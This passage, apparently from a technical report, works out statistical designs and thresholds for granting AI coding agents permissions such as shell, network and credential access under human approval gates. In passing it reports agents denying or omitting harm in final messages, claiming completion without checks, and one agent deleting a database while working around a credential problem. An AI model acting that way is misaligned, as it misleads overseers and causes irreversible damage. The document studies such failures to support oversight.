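Randomising by run may be good enough for A in a sealed sandbox that the company resets after each run. The company would still have to check that developers don't steer risky tasks towards the runs with the shell.

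### Parallel arms and stepped wedges

The simplest design has parallel arms. The company randomly picks six of its twelve teams to receive B, while the other six continue without it over the same months. Company-wide changes, such as a new model or a busy season, then affect both arms. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* describes a "rising tide", in which results change at sites both with and without the intervention.

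In a stepped-wedge design, every team starts without the grant and eventually gets it, in random order. Hospitals and public health agencies often use this design when they plan to introduce something everywhere but can't do it all at once. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn that time confounds the comparison, because the observations without the intervention come, on average, from earlier dates. They prefer parallel arms where feasible. The control teams can still receive the grant at the end if it proves safe, which addresses the common complaint that a control group misses out.

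A stepped wedge may be the only randomised design that managers will accept, and since each team serves partly as its own comparison, it can need fewer teams when teams differ greatly. But it promises every team the permission, which is hard to justify while the permission's safety is in doubt. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) describes a dispute over Ebola vaccines. Some researchers wanted a stepped wedge because the vaccines had passed early safety trials, while others wanted to reassess safety and feared that changes in the epidemic would obscure the result. A company testing permissions should make each wave conditional on the results of earlier ones. The first wave then works somewhat like a canary release, in which a small share of users gets a change first.

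### Twelve teams in four waves

Suppose the company grants B to its twelve teams in four random waves of three, beginning in month 2. At the start of month 3, every team also moves to a new model. For this example, the rate is 10 incidents per 10,000 runs at the outset, B adds 20 and the new model adds 15. The expected rates are:

| Wave | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 (new model) | Month 4 | Month 5 |
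|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 with B | 45 with B | 45 with B | 45 with B |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 45 with B | 45 with B | 45 with B |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 45 with B | 45 with B |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 45 with B |

Wave 2 receives B and the new model together. Its rate rises from 10 to 45, but we can't tell from wave 2 alone how much of the increase came from each. Hargreaves and colleagues call this kind of before-and-after comparison "horizontal". A "vertical" comparison is between teams with B and teams without it in the same month. In month 3, waves 1 and 2 have 45 incidents and waves 3 and 4 have 25. All four use the new model, so the difference of 20 is the effect of B.

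The model's effect is visible in the teams whose permissions did not change. Waves 3 and 4 go from 10 to 25 without B, and wave 1 goes from 30 to 45 with it. Both rise by 15, so the new model adds the same risk with a network connection as without one. If wave 1 had risen by 25 instead, the extra 10 would be an interaction between B and the model.

Pooling the months would overstate the effect of B by nearly half, because most of the work with B came after the upgrade. The ten wave-months with B average 43.5 incidents and the ten without it average 14.5, a gap of 29. Medical researchers have often made the same mistake. According to a report in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (Kanaan, Mdege and colleagues, 2016), 67% of published stepped-wedge trials did not adjust for trends over time. In one trial, the treatment looked beneficial before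 that adjustment, but afterward it appeared to have no effect and may have done harm.

The standard analysis combines both kinds of comparison in a model:

incident rate of team i in month j = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + θXᵢⱼ + chance error

Here μ is an overall level, αᵢ is how far team i usually differs from it, βⱼ is whatever changed for everyone in month j, and Xᵢⱼ is 1 if team i has the grant in month j and 0 if not. The effect of the upgrade is included in β, so θ is the effect of B alone. This works only if the upgrade reaches all the teams at the same time and affects them in a similar way. If administrators upgraded each team on the day it received B, we would again be unable to separate the effect of the upgrade from that of B.

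Months 1 and 5 contribute little to the comparison because all the teams are in the same condition. At 2,000 runs per team per month, each condition has 12,000 runs in month 3, with 54 expected incidents in one and 30 in the other. That difference is about 2.6 standard errors if the runs are independent, and less if they are not.

The model also assumes that B has its full effect immediately and that the effect stays constant. Developers might use network access cautiously at first and carelessly by the third month. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) warns that when an effect changes with time since the start, a model that assumes a constant effect can produce an estimate with the wrong sign. The company could then conclude that B prevents incidents when it causes them. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) recommends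 letting the effect vary unless there is compelling evidence that it is immediate. Month 5 allows a partial check, because wave 1 is then in its fourth month with B and wave 4 is in its first. A higher incident rate in wave 1 would suggest that the harm grows.

Teams may not keep to the schedule. Kanaan and colleagues also include a trial of obstetric training in twelve Scottish maternity units, assigned to three steps in groups of four. Some units started early, some started late, and some spread the training over several steps. The investigators planned to analyse the units as originally assigned and then check how the actual dates changed the result. A company will have the same problem when a team with a deadline asks for B a month early.

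To study B and C together, the company could use a factorial stepped wedge, in which half the teams receive B and then add C, and the other half receive C and then add B. *A generalized multiple-intervention stepped wedge design framework for treatment effect estimation* (Levy and Yamal, 2026) analyses such a design with eight groups and six periods, using a model with a term for the joint effect. Power was lower for the joint effect than for the separate effects under every correlation pattern examined. The design also ends with every team holding both permissions, the combination the company most wants to postpone.

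### Switching a permission on and off

Hemming and Taljaard limit their advice to interventions that are hard to withdraw. A hospital can't easily undo its midwives' training, but an administrator can withdraw an agent's permission by changing a setting, so the company can use study designs that many medical researchers can't.

A switchback experiment turns a change on and off for a whole system in randomly chosen periods. It suits cases where users affect each other too much to be compared in separate groups. Its precision is limited by the number of periods, however much activity each contains. In *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, Liu and Zhong (2026) give the example of 20,000 ride requests divided into 20 blocks, which provide only 20 independent assignments. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes designs that randomise over several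 units as well as over time. The company could randomly choose six of its twelve teams to have B each week. This would give it 120 team-weeks in ten weeks and let it compare teams with and without B in every week.

The main threat is carryover, in which one period affects the next. An agent might install a harmful package on Friday that does its damage on Monday, after B is off. Liu and Zhong's test discards the first part of each stretch, so that earlier assignments no longer matter. They also consider anticipation, since developers who know that network access returns on Monday may save their riskiest tasks for then.

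Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, study systems in which the influence of the past fades at a steady rate. In standard switchback designs, the error shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long. Without carryover, the experiment would only need to be four times as long, and discarding the data from a suitable "burn-in" period after each switch comes close to that.

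Perhaps no burn-in is long enough for C. A password that an agent copied into a file still works after the company withdraws permission to read passwords, so the company would have to replace the credentials at each switch and search for copies. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists strong carryover, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems as cases where switchbacks may be unsuitable. All three can occur with agents that have credentials. Switching is more promising for A, because resetting the sandbox can erase its effects.

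Withdrawing permissions can also help find a cause after the company has granted a bundle. Suppose all teams have A, B and C, and the rate is 50 incidents per 10,000 runs, as in the earlier eight-cell example. The company randomly chooses some teams to lose A, some to lose B, some to lose C and some to keep everything. It should expect 50 incidents per 10,000 runs without A, 10 without B and 10 without C. A is therefore an unlikely cause, and the extra incidents probably come from an interaction between B and C, because removing either one stops them.

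Random choice matters here because companies tend to withdraw permissions after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably look better even if the permission had nothing to do with the incidents. A stronger test, called a reversal design, restores the permission to see whether incidents return. Restoring a suspected cause is hard to justify outside a sandbox unless the incidents are minor.

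### What early drug trials can teach

Medicine has a long-established procedure for taking risky steps in order. A phase I trial gives a new drug to a small number of patients to find the highest dose with acceptable side effects. According to *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials*, researchers start with a dose they consider safe based on animal data or experience with other diseases. In the common "3+3" design, three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher dose, and if one does, the next three usually receive the same dose. After a preset number of serious side effects, the trial stops and the next lower dose becomes the maximum. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* reports that 96.7% of phase I trials published in 2007 and 2008 used the 3+3 design.

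The steps also get smaller in percentage terms. A traditional sequence raises the dose by 100%, then 67%, 50%, 40% and 33%. A company could widen B in the same way, from 10 approved destinations to 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93. But destinations, unlike units of a drug, differ in risk, and one file-sharing site may be riskier than the other 92 together. The more useful lesson is to write down, before each step, which results will allow the next step and which will end the expansion.

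The numbers used in clinical trials do not transfer to AI agents. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* puts the target rate of serious side effects at about 20–33%, which doctors may accept for a serious disease. At a rate of 30%, three patients in a row will avoid serious side effects about a third of the time, so three clean results are weak but still informative evidence. But an agent that causes an incident in one run out of 1,000 will complete three clean runs 99.7% of the time. Trial patients have also consented to the risk, while an agent's mistakes can affect customers who do not know an experiment is under way.

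Doses of one drug can be ranked from low to high, but permissions have no such single order. Chen and colleagues study a method for testing drug combinations, which is closer to the company's problem. Patients receive combinations in a planned sequence until the first serious side effect. The statisticians then compare several possible toxicity rankings, select the one that best fits the results so far, and use it to choose the combination for the next patients. If none of these rankings is close enough to the truth, the trial can settle on a combination that is too toxic or stay at one that is needlessly weak. The company would make the equivalent mistake if it considered only rankings in which B and C together are safer than A and B together.

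### Combinations too dangerous to try on real users

A company may reasonably refuse to give real teams an agent with both open network access and production passwords just to complete an experiment. But results from agents with only one of these permissions can't replace results from agents with both. Cancer researchers have the same difficulty, and *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* notes that data on single drugs may not be enough to describe the safety of a combination.

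The company can run the dangerous cell in a sandbox, with fake passwords, a simulated network and a copy of the database. GitHub distinguishes between previewing a workflow's changes and letting it make them on a safe target. A preview is usually enough to judge the agent's decisions. Real writes to a disposable copy also test whether the system handles permissions, duplicate requests and simultaneous changes as expected.

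The company should run all four combinations of B and C in the sandbox and estimate the interaction there. If it tested only the dangerous combination in the sandbox and compared it with production results for the others, the effect of the permissions would be confounded with differences in tasks, data and users. Running all four also lets the company compare the three safer combinations with the same ones in production. If their rates are far lower in the sandbox, its tasks are probably too easy, and a clean result for the dangerous combination deserves little trust.

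A bad result in the sandbox is enough reason to refuse the combination without a trial on users. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a good result may support a move to small, bounded, closely monitored and preferably reversible effects in production, but not immediate use of everything the company might eventually allow. For B and C, that could mean one approved destination and a password that opens only a database the company can restore within minutes.

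## How many clean runs justify a grant

Suppose a developer has approved every network connection the agent has proposed since the company began testing permission B, and none has done any harm. The approvals take time, so the company wants to know when it can stop requiring them and grant the permission. A common rule is to do this after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, object that people chose this number without deriving it from a level of risk the operator had accepted.

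### What a clean record rules out

If an agent causes an incident in a share ε of its runs, and the runs are independent, it completes N runs without one with probability (1 − ε)^N. The company can rule out any rate that would make its clean record too unlikely. If δ is the probability that it counts as too unlikely, the upper confidence bound is the rate that satisfies

(1 − ε)^N = δ

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the number of clean runs that a chosen limit requires:

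N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For low rates, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so N is about 3/ε. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Highest acceptable incident rate | Clean runs needed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

These are minimums, because real runs are not fully independent. They also assume no incidents. If the company decides in advance to tolerate one incident, it needs 93 runs instead of 59 to show an incident rate below 5%.

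After ten clean approvals, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 25.9%. An agent that failed that often would still pass ten runs in a row one time in twenty, so ten approvals are too few to tell it from a flawless one. The agent may be far better, because the bound is only the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out. It is not the chance that the eleventh run fails. To estimate that chance, the company needs an assumption about how common good and bad agents were before the test. Taneja and Weber calculate that if every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the chance is 1 in 12, or about 8.3%. A company whose earlier agents rarely failed would expect a lower chance.

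The 95% is how often the test stops a bad agent, and the share of promoted agents that are good can be much lower. Suppose the company tests 100 agents with the 29-run rule, and 90 of them fail in 10% of runs while the other ten never fail. About four of the bad agents pass by luck, along with all ten good ones, so about 30% of the promoted agents are bad. If half of the 100 were good, under 5% of the promoted agents would be bad.

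### Tolerances by class of action

Taneja and Weber work at Pheo Inc, which develops and sells a gate, a program that checks each command an agent is about to run. The gate sorts commands into 33 classes and keeps a separate count for each class on each resource, so an agent can earn permission to edit documentation in one repository without gaining permissions elsewhere. Each human approval adds one to the count, and a rejection resets it to zero. When the count reaches a threshold, the class "graduates" and the gate stops requiring human approval for commands in that class on that resource.

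They propose that the operator first state how often it could tolerate a failure in each class, then calculate the threshold from the zero-incident formula:

| Classes of action | Tolerated failure rate | Clean approvals in a row | Expected approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reading files, administering issues (8 classes) | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Shell commands, boilerplate code, screen interaction (5) | 5% | 59 | 392 |
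| Business logic, dependencies, ordinary merges, typed input (7) | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| Severe or irreversible actions (13) | 0% | Never graduates | – |

The last row includes credential access, destructive commands, deployments, changes to access rights, and downloading code and running it in one step. Taneja and Weber argue that a clean record cannot make an unrecoverable action recoverable. In the running example, the company's agent would need 59 clean approvals in a row to get the shell (A), while a human would always have to approve access to credentials (C). Ordinary network connections would count as shell commands, but B would not cover a script that the agent downloads and immediately runs.

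The never-graduates rule rests on a judgement about severity. The formula only confirms that no finite number of clean runs meets a tolerance of exactly zero. A company could reasonably disagree about one of the classes, for instance if its credentials only give access to a test database that it can rebuild in minutes.

Pheo's product doesn't yet follow the table. It enforces the 13 permanent exclusions, but the other 20 classes share a single threshold with a default of ten, which Taneja and Weber acknowledge is 3 to 15 times too low by their own tolerances. They proposed those tolerances without surveying operators.

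The expected totals in the last column are much larger than the thresholds because of the reset. If p is the probability that an action passes review, the average number of reviewed actions before the first unbroken series of N is

(1 − p^N) / ((1 − p) p^N)

Taneja and Weber calculate it for an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the tolerance. A better agent graduates much sooner, as the formula gives for the 59-approval threshold:

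| Agent's true rejection rate | Expected reviews before 59 clean approvals in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61 |
| 1% | 81 |
| 5% | 392 |
| 10% | About 5,000 |

The last row shows a flaw in the rule. An agent that fails one time in ten, twice the tolerance, still graduates if the operator keeps reviewing long enough. The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt at 59 clean approvals, and the reset allows unlimited attempts. A company could cap the number of attempts or keep earlier rejections in the calculation. Taneja and Weber consider a running statistical estimate that would include earlier rejections, but prefer a plain count because an auditor can replay it from the log.

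The reviews also take a lot of human attention. In one test, an agent followed the instructions of 53 add-ons, and the gate made 170 decisions, 145 of them about ordinary shell commands. At that rate of shell-command decisions, an operator would install about 143 add-ons before completing the 392 expected approvals. Taneja and Weber think several hundred approvals, spread over months, are a plausible amount of work for frequent, low-harm actions. For rarer actions, they treat the calculation as a record of what an operator can't responsibly automate.

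### From one action to a quarter's work

A limit per action that sounds strict can still permit many incidents. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions produce an average of five failures, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Taneja and Weber therefore advise operators who have a quarterly failure budget to work backwards from it to the limit per action. They also note that each class graduates separately, so an operator running many counts will wrongly graduate a few classes.

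If the company expects 1,000 unattended runs next quarter and wants at most a 5% chance of any incident, the incident rate can be at most about one in 19,500 runs. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes about 58,400 clean runs. With the same risk limit and confidence level, the company needs about 58 times as many clean runs as it expects to make in whatever period it wants to cover. If it could accept an average of one incident a quarter, 2,995 clean runs would be enough.

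If we assume, as we did for the 8.3% figure, that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, an agent that has completed 1,000 clean runs has only about an even chance of completing another 1,000 without a failure.

The number of attempts a clean record can cover also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress between attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a harm that requires several steps in order, with testers starting the agent at each step from a prepared state. In its example, the agent fails all ten tests of each of four steps. This record is meant to show, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing all four steps. That conclusion holds for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps each step it has passed.

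A coding agent keeps its progress between runs when one run leaves behind a copied token or an installed package that a later run can use. If the company resets the sandbox after every run, the same test record covers many more attempts. However, the calculation assumes that the agent never does better at a step in deployment than it did in the tests, and the company can't use the tests to check this.

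### Rules that count corrections or patients

*The Digital Apprentice*, by two researchers at Pheo, proposes another promotion rule. Each skill has its own autonomy level and moves from observation to a sandbox, then to drafts that a human approves, and finally to autonomous work. The system groups outputs into consecutive windows of equal size and records the share that a human corrected in each. For promotion, this share must be below a ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the operator has a validated quality score, enough outputs must also pass it.

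Read literally, the requirement to improve would block a flawless agent, because an agent that needed no corrections in either window has not improved. An agent whose quality has not changed will also often appear to improve by chance, so most of the protection comes from the ceiling. How strong the ceiling is depends on the size of the window, which the framework does not specify. With no corrections in a window of ten outputs, a correction rate of 25.9% is still possible; with none in a window of 59, the figure is about 5%. In the pilot, another model scored answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. The pilot did not test whether skills performed well after promotion.

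Demotion needs less evidence than promotion. Either corrections above a second threshold or inputs that look too unfamiliar are enough. This asymmetry is reasonable because a mistaken promotion can cause an incident, while a mistaken demotion adds a few unnecessary approvals.

Utah is piloting an AI prescribing system whose autonomy expands in three stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how the system, from the company Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. In the first stage, limited to 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample. Nolla Health sells the service from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves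 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

If all 100 patients in the first stage received appropriate prescriptions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 3%. After 500 clean cases it would be 0.6%, or one patient in 167. A serious harm that affected one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 patients.

A completely clean first stage is unlikely, however. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the physician would object about four times in the first 100 cases, and the chance of no objections would be less than 2%. The pilot must therefore allow some disagreements or count only more serious errors. ASCO AI in Oncology gives patient numbers for the first two stages but no error rate that would delay the next stage. A number of cases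 without an error limit controls the pace of an expansion but is not a statistical rule for promotion.

The system's narrow scope makes a looser bound easier to accept. It chooses only from preapproved treatments, does not offer oral medication, and does not treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires any amendment to the company's safety protocol to be in writing and signed by all parties, so the operator can't change it alone. The agreement lasts 12 months, does not endorse the product, and bars Nolla Health from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

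The bound on the error rate depends on how an operator groups the cases. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physician review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10% of prescriptions. With no errors, 250 cases in one class would put the bound for that class at 1.2%. If the 250 cases were split equally among ten classes, each class would have only 25, and its bound would be about 11%. A company that pools approvals for reading files, running scripts and opening connections likewise has fewer cases of each action than its total.

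### Approved runs measure the agent and the reviewer together

All these rules rely on supervised work, but the grant removes the supervision. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful connection in 2% of runs and the developer stops nine out of ten. The company sees an incident rate of 0.2% while approvals are in place. After the grant, the rate will be 2% if nothing else changes.

Counting every rejection as a failure solves part of this problem, because the record then includes the harmful actions that the developer caught. But the ones the developer missed still look like clean approvals. If the reviewer catches a share s of harmful actions, the rejection rate is sε, and the number of clean approvals needed becomes

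N = ln δ / ln(1 − sε)

A 5% limit on harmful actions requires 59 clean approvals from a reviewer who catches every harmful action, 119 from one who catches half, and 598 from one who catches a tenth. No number is enough if the reviewer approves everything without reading it. Developers who see too many prompts drift towards doing this, so a busy reviewer can produce a long clean record quickly.

Reviewers also influence the agent in ways that a count of rejections doesn't capture. A developer who is watching may correct a misunderstanding before it leads to a harmful proposal, or save risky tasks for a quieter day. Taneja and Weber concede that their count measures the failure rate under review, while the operator needs the failure rate without review. They say they know of no way to work out the second rate from the log alone.

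Sometimes nobody has checked the result at all. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied 45 real sessions with coding agents and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. Of 322 tasks that agents marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim of completion. If 14 of a company's 59 "clean" runs ended unchecked, only 45 would count as clean, and the bound would rise from 5% to 6.4%.

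The company can try to measure separately how often the reviewer misses bad actions. *The Digital Apprentice* recommends periodic seeded checks, in which the operator plants actions that a careful reviewer should reject. If the reviewer catches all 20 planted actions, the zero-incident formula shows that the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Allowing for that miss rate raises the upper limit on the agent's own failure rate after 59 clean approvals from 5% to about 5.8%, at somewhat lower overall confidence. A small set of planted actions can therefore correct for a reviewer who approves too easily, but only for the kinds of failure that the company thought to plant. Reviewers who know about the checks may also read more carefully while the checks last.

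In a blind audit, a second reviewer looks for actual mistakes by examining a random sample of approved and rejected actions without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. If 300 sampled approved actions all turn out to be harmless, the share of harmful actions among those approved is probably below 1%. Rejected actions are harder to judge because nobody saw what they would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same difficulty in cars. If a safety monitor brakes and the car avoids a crash, the outcome does not show whether braking was necessary. Assessors have to use the logs to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their simulation.

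Salako and Muhammad also find that missing detail in logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious. In their main example, the log records that the monitor made an error but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. An agent's approval log has the same defect if it records "rejected" for both a harmful command and an unnecessary one.

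Shadow mode removes the reviewer's influence on the count. The agent proposes actions on real work without carrying them out, a developer does the work as usual, and graders later score every proposal. The company could collect 2,995 proposals this way without risking an incident. But the agent never sees the results of its own actions, so its later proposals no longer resemble those of a working agent. The PocketOS agent deleted a database after it ran into a credential problem and searched for a way around it. A shadow test that stopped at the first proposed step might never reach such a point. Running the later steps on a disposable copy helps to the extent that the copy resembles the real system.

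None of these methods shows how the agent performs on real tasks without approval. The second stage of the Utah pilot does, because the physician reviews prescriptions only after the system has issued them. A company can do the same at low risk when the agent's actions are reversible. For example, Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions would give a reviewer time to find and reverse a mistaken one. If the company randomly assigns some runs to approval in advance and others to review afterwards, the difference in incident rates measures how much protection the approvals provided.

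### What earlier evidence is worth

The zero-incident formula leaves out everything the company knew before the first run, so it can require an impractical number of clean runs when the target incident rate is very low. A RAND Corporation study applied the formula to self-driving cars, using the 2013 death rate for American drivers of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. It concluded that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers.

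*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take prior knowledge into account. Bayesian methods start with a probability for every possible failure rate and update these probabilities as data arrive. With few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which an assessor can rarely justify in detail. The conservative version requires much less, mainly the assessor's confidence, θ, that the system meets an ambitious target. It then gives the least favourable result across all sets of starting probabilities consistent with that information.

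Let t be the target rate and p the higher rate that the company needs to rule out. After N clean runs, the least favourable confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is

θ(1 − t)^N / [θ(1 − t)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^N]

The worst case places the remaining doubt just above the limit p, because a system that barely exceeds the limit is the hardest to detect. Zhao and colleagues set the target for cars at a hundredth of the human death rate. A fleet needs 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence that it meets the target is 90%, and 476 million if that confidence is 10%. The 69 million miles is a quarter of RAND's figure.

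The same formula gives the following requirements for an agent with a limit of one incident in 1,000 runs and a target a hundred times lower:

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the target | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 755 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 10% | 5,191 |

The ordinary formula requires 2,995 runs, almost the same number as a prior confidence of 50% would require. At 95% prior confidence, the company would need no runs, because it would be assuming the conclusion. Any reduction in runs therefore depends entirely on how well the company can support its prior figure. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety systems that work without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They also suggest asking what share of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved safe. The closest equivalent for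 a coding agent is a sandbox. If engineers have verified that it blocks every unapproved destination, they have reason to expect few incidents from B without relying on the model's judgement. A vendor's general description of its model as safe would justify much less prior confidence.

The method also requires much more evidence after failures. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a fleet that has had 43 deaths would need to drive to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 79 billion. A company can't use the conservative method to get quick approval and then return to the classical calculation when incidents occur.

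Prior evidence can determine the size of the first grant as well as the length of the test. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator limits early deployment to a short period that the existing evidence supports. Safe operation during that period then supports a longer one. To do this, the company would allow B for a limited number of runs and use the record from each batch to set the size of the next.

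### When a clean record expires

The formulas assume that the agent and its work stay the same. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that redesigning a vehicle after an early incident could make the earlier data obsolete. Coding agents change more easily than cars. A vendor can replace the model behind a product while the permissions stay the same, and the old clean runs are then evidence about a different agent.

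Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of a vehicle's driving record still counts after an update. They start with a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to meet the limit with 90% prior confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed.

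The old evidence seems to do harm in the last figure because the first version began with strong evidence that it met the target, such as verified safety systems, while the new version has only an 80% chance of being at least as good as its predecessor. An assessor who has equally strong evidence about the new version should use it. More miles with the old version can't remove the doubt about the new one. At 80% confidence, a longer record reduces the requirement at first but eventually increases it, because an extremely clean record may mean that the old version was exceptional, and the new version could more easily fall short of that standard.

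A record of clean runs can also lose its value when conditions change, even if the agent has not been updated. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, by the independent researcher Mehdi Shajari, distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to current conditions. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests in a normal market. During a severe disruption, the test results are still valid, but they don't apply to the market in which the agent is now trading. The operator should then reduce the agent's authority, for example by lowering its trading limits or requiring human approval. Once the operator has applicable evidence again, it can restore that authority, up to a ceiling set separately.

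The framework also covers actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Each change in the agent's authority creates a new version number, and every action carries the number that was current when it was approved. If an order is approved under version 41 and version 42 lowers the trading limit while the order is still queued, the system rejects the order and requires a new decision. Shajari tested this in a trading prototype with a simulated broker. The framework defines when evidence stops counting but not how many clean runs are enough. A company would need to combine it with a calculation like those above.

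For permission C, the two requirements can conflict. In the earlier example, the agent uses credentials in about 100 runs a week. With 90% prior confidence, the company could meet the limit of one incident in 1,000 runs after about eight weeks. If the vendor then replaces the model, and the company is 99% confident that the new one is no worse, it needs about 200 more clean runs, which take two weeks. If it is 80% confident, it needs about 1,900 clean runs, which take 19 weeks. A vendor that releases a new model every two months would replace the model again before the company had finished those runs.

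## What incident rates realistic deployment volumes can detect

About 3,000 runs without an incident are enough to show that an agent's incident rate is below one in 1,000. Finding out whether permission B raised the rate requires comparing two arms and takes far more runs, about 47,000 to detect a rise from one to two in 1,000.

### Runs needed to compare two arms

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true incident rates in the two arms. Each arm then needs approximately this many runs:

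n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates the company will tolerate. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction (a two-sided test), z_α/2 is 1.96, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84, so the square of their sum is about 7.85. When incidents are rare, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of about √((p₁ + p₂)/n), and the formula gives the n at which the true difference is 2.8 standard errors.

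If B doubles a rate of p, the sum of the rates is 3p and the difference is p, so

n ≈ 7.85 × 3p / p² ≈ 23.5 / p

The company should then expect 23.5 incidents without B and 47 with it, or about 70 in total. That total doesn't depend on p. Rarer incidents only take longer to reach it, as the table shows for three assumed volumes, with the runs split equally between the arms:

| Rate without B | Runs per arm | Days at 200 runs a day | Days at 10,000 a day | Days at 1,000,000 a day |
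|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,350 | 24 | 0.5 | Under 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 235 | 5 | Under 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 2,350 | 47 | 0.5 |
| 0.001% | 2,350,000 | 23,500 | 470 | 5 |

A small company with 200 runs a day could detect a doubling of the incident rate from 1% in under a month, but a doubling from 0.001% would take 64 years to detect. A vendor with a million runs a day could detect that smaller change in five days. The shortest times in the table are too optimistic because an experiment that lasts an hour covers only the tasks people happened to do in that hour.

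To distinguish a 1% rate from 0.5%, the formula requires 4,710 trials per arm, close to the 4,670 that Kaur (2026) reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The formula's figure is slightly higher because it leaves out a correction that matters only when incidents are common. A one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in one direction, needs 3,679.

Showing that one system's incident rate is below 1%, which Kaur calls certification, takes only 299 trials with no incidents. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is therefore large enough to certify a model at 1%, but a test using it has only 22.6% power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

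The calculation includes only the incidents that the company notices. If it notices half of them, it needs twice as many runs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that the agent omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. A company that learned of incidents only from messages like Gemini's would notice 43% of them and need 2.3 times as many runs.

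Detecting a change in a rare fault can take millions of responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. These were faults in chat responses rather than agent incidents, but many were about as rare as the incidents in the table. Hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 cases per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a change that would take about 99,000 responses per arm to detect. Self-harm content fell from 5.0 to 3.7, which would take about 4 million per arm to detect. The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

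### When a clean result carries little evidence

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind about two possibilities, that a system has an elevated incident rate p or that its rate is only half as high. After n clean runs, the odds in favour of the elevated rate shrink by the factor

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

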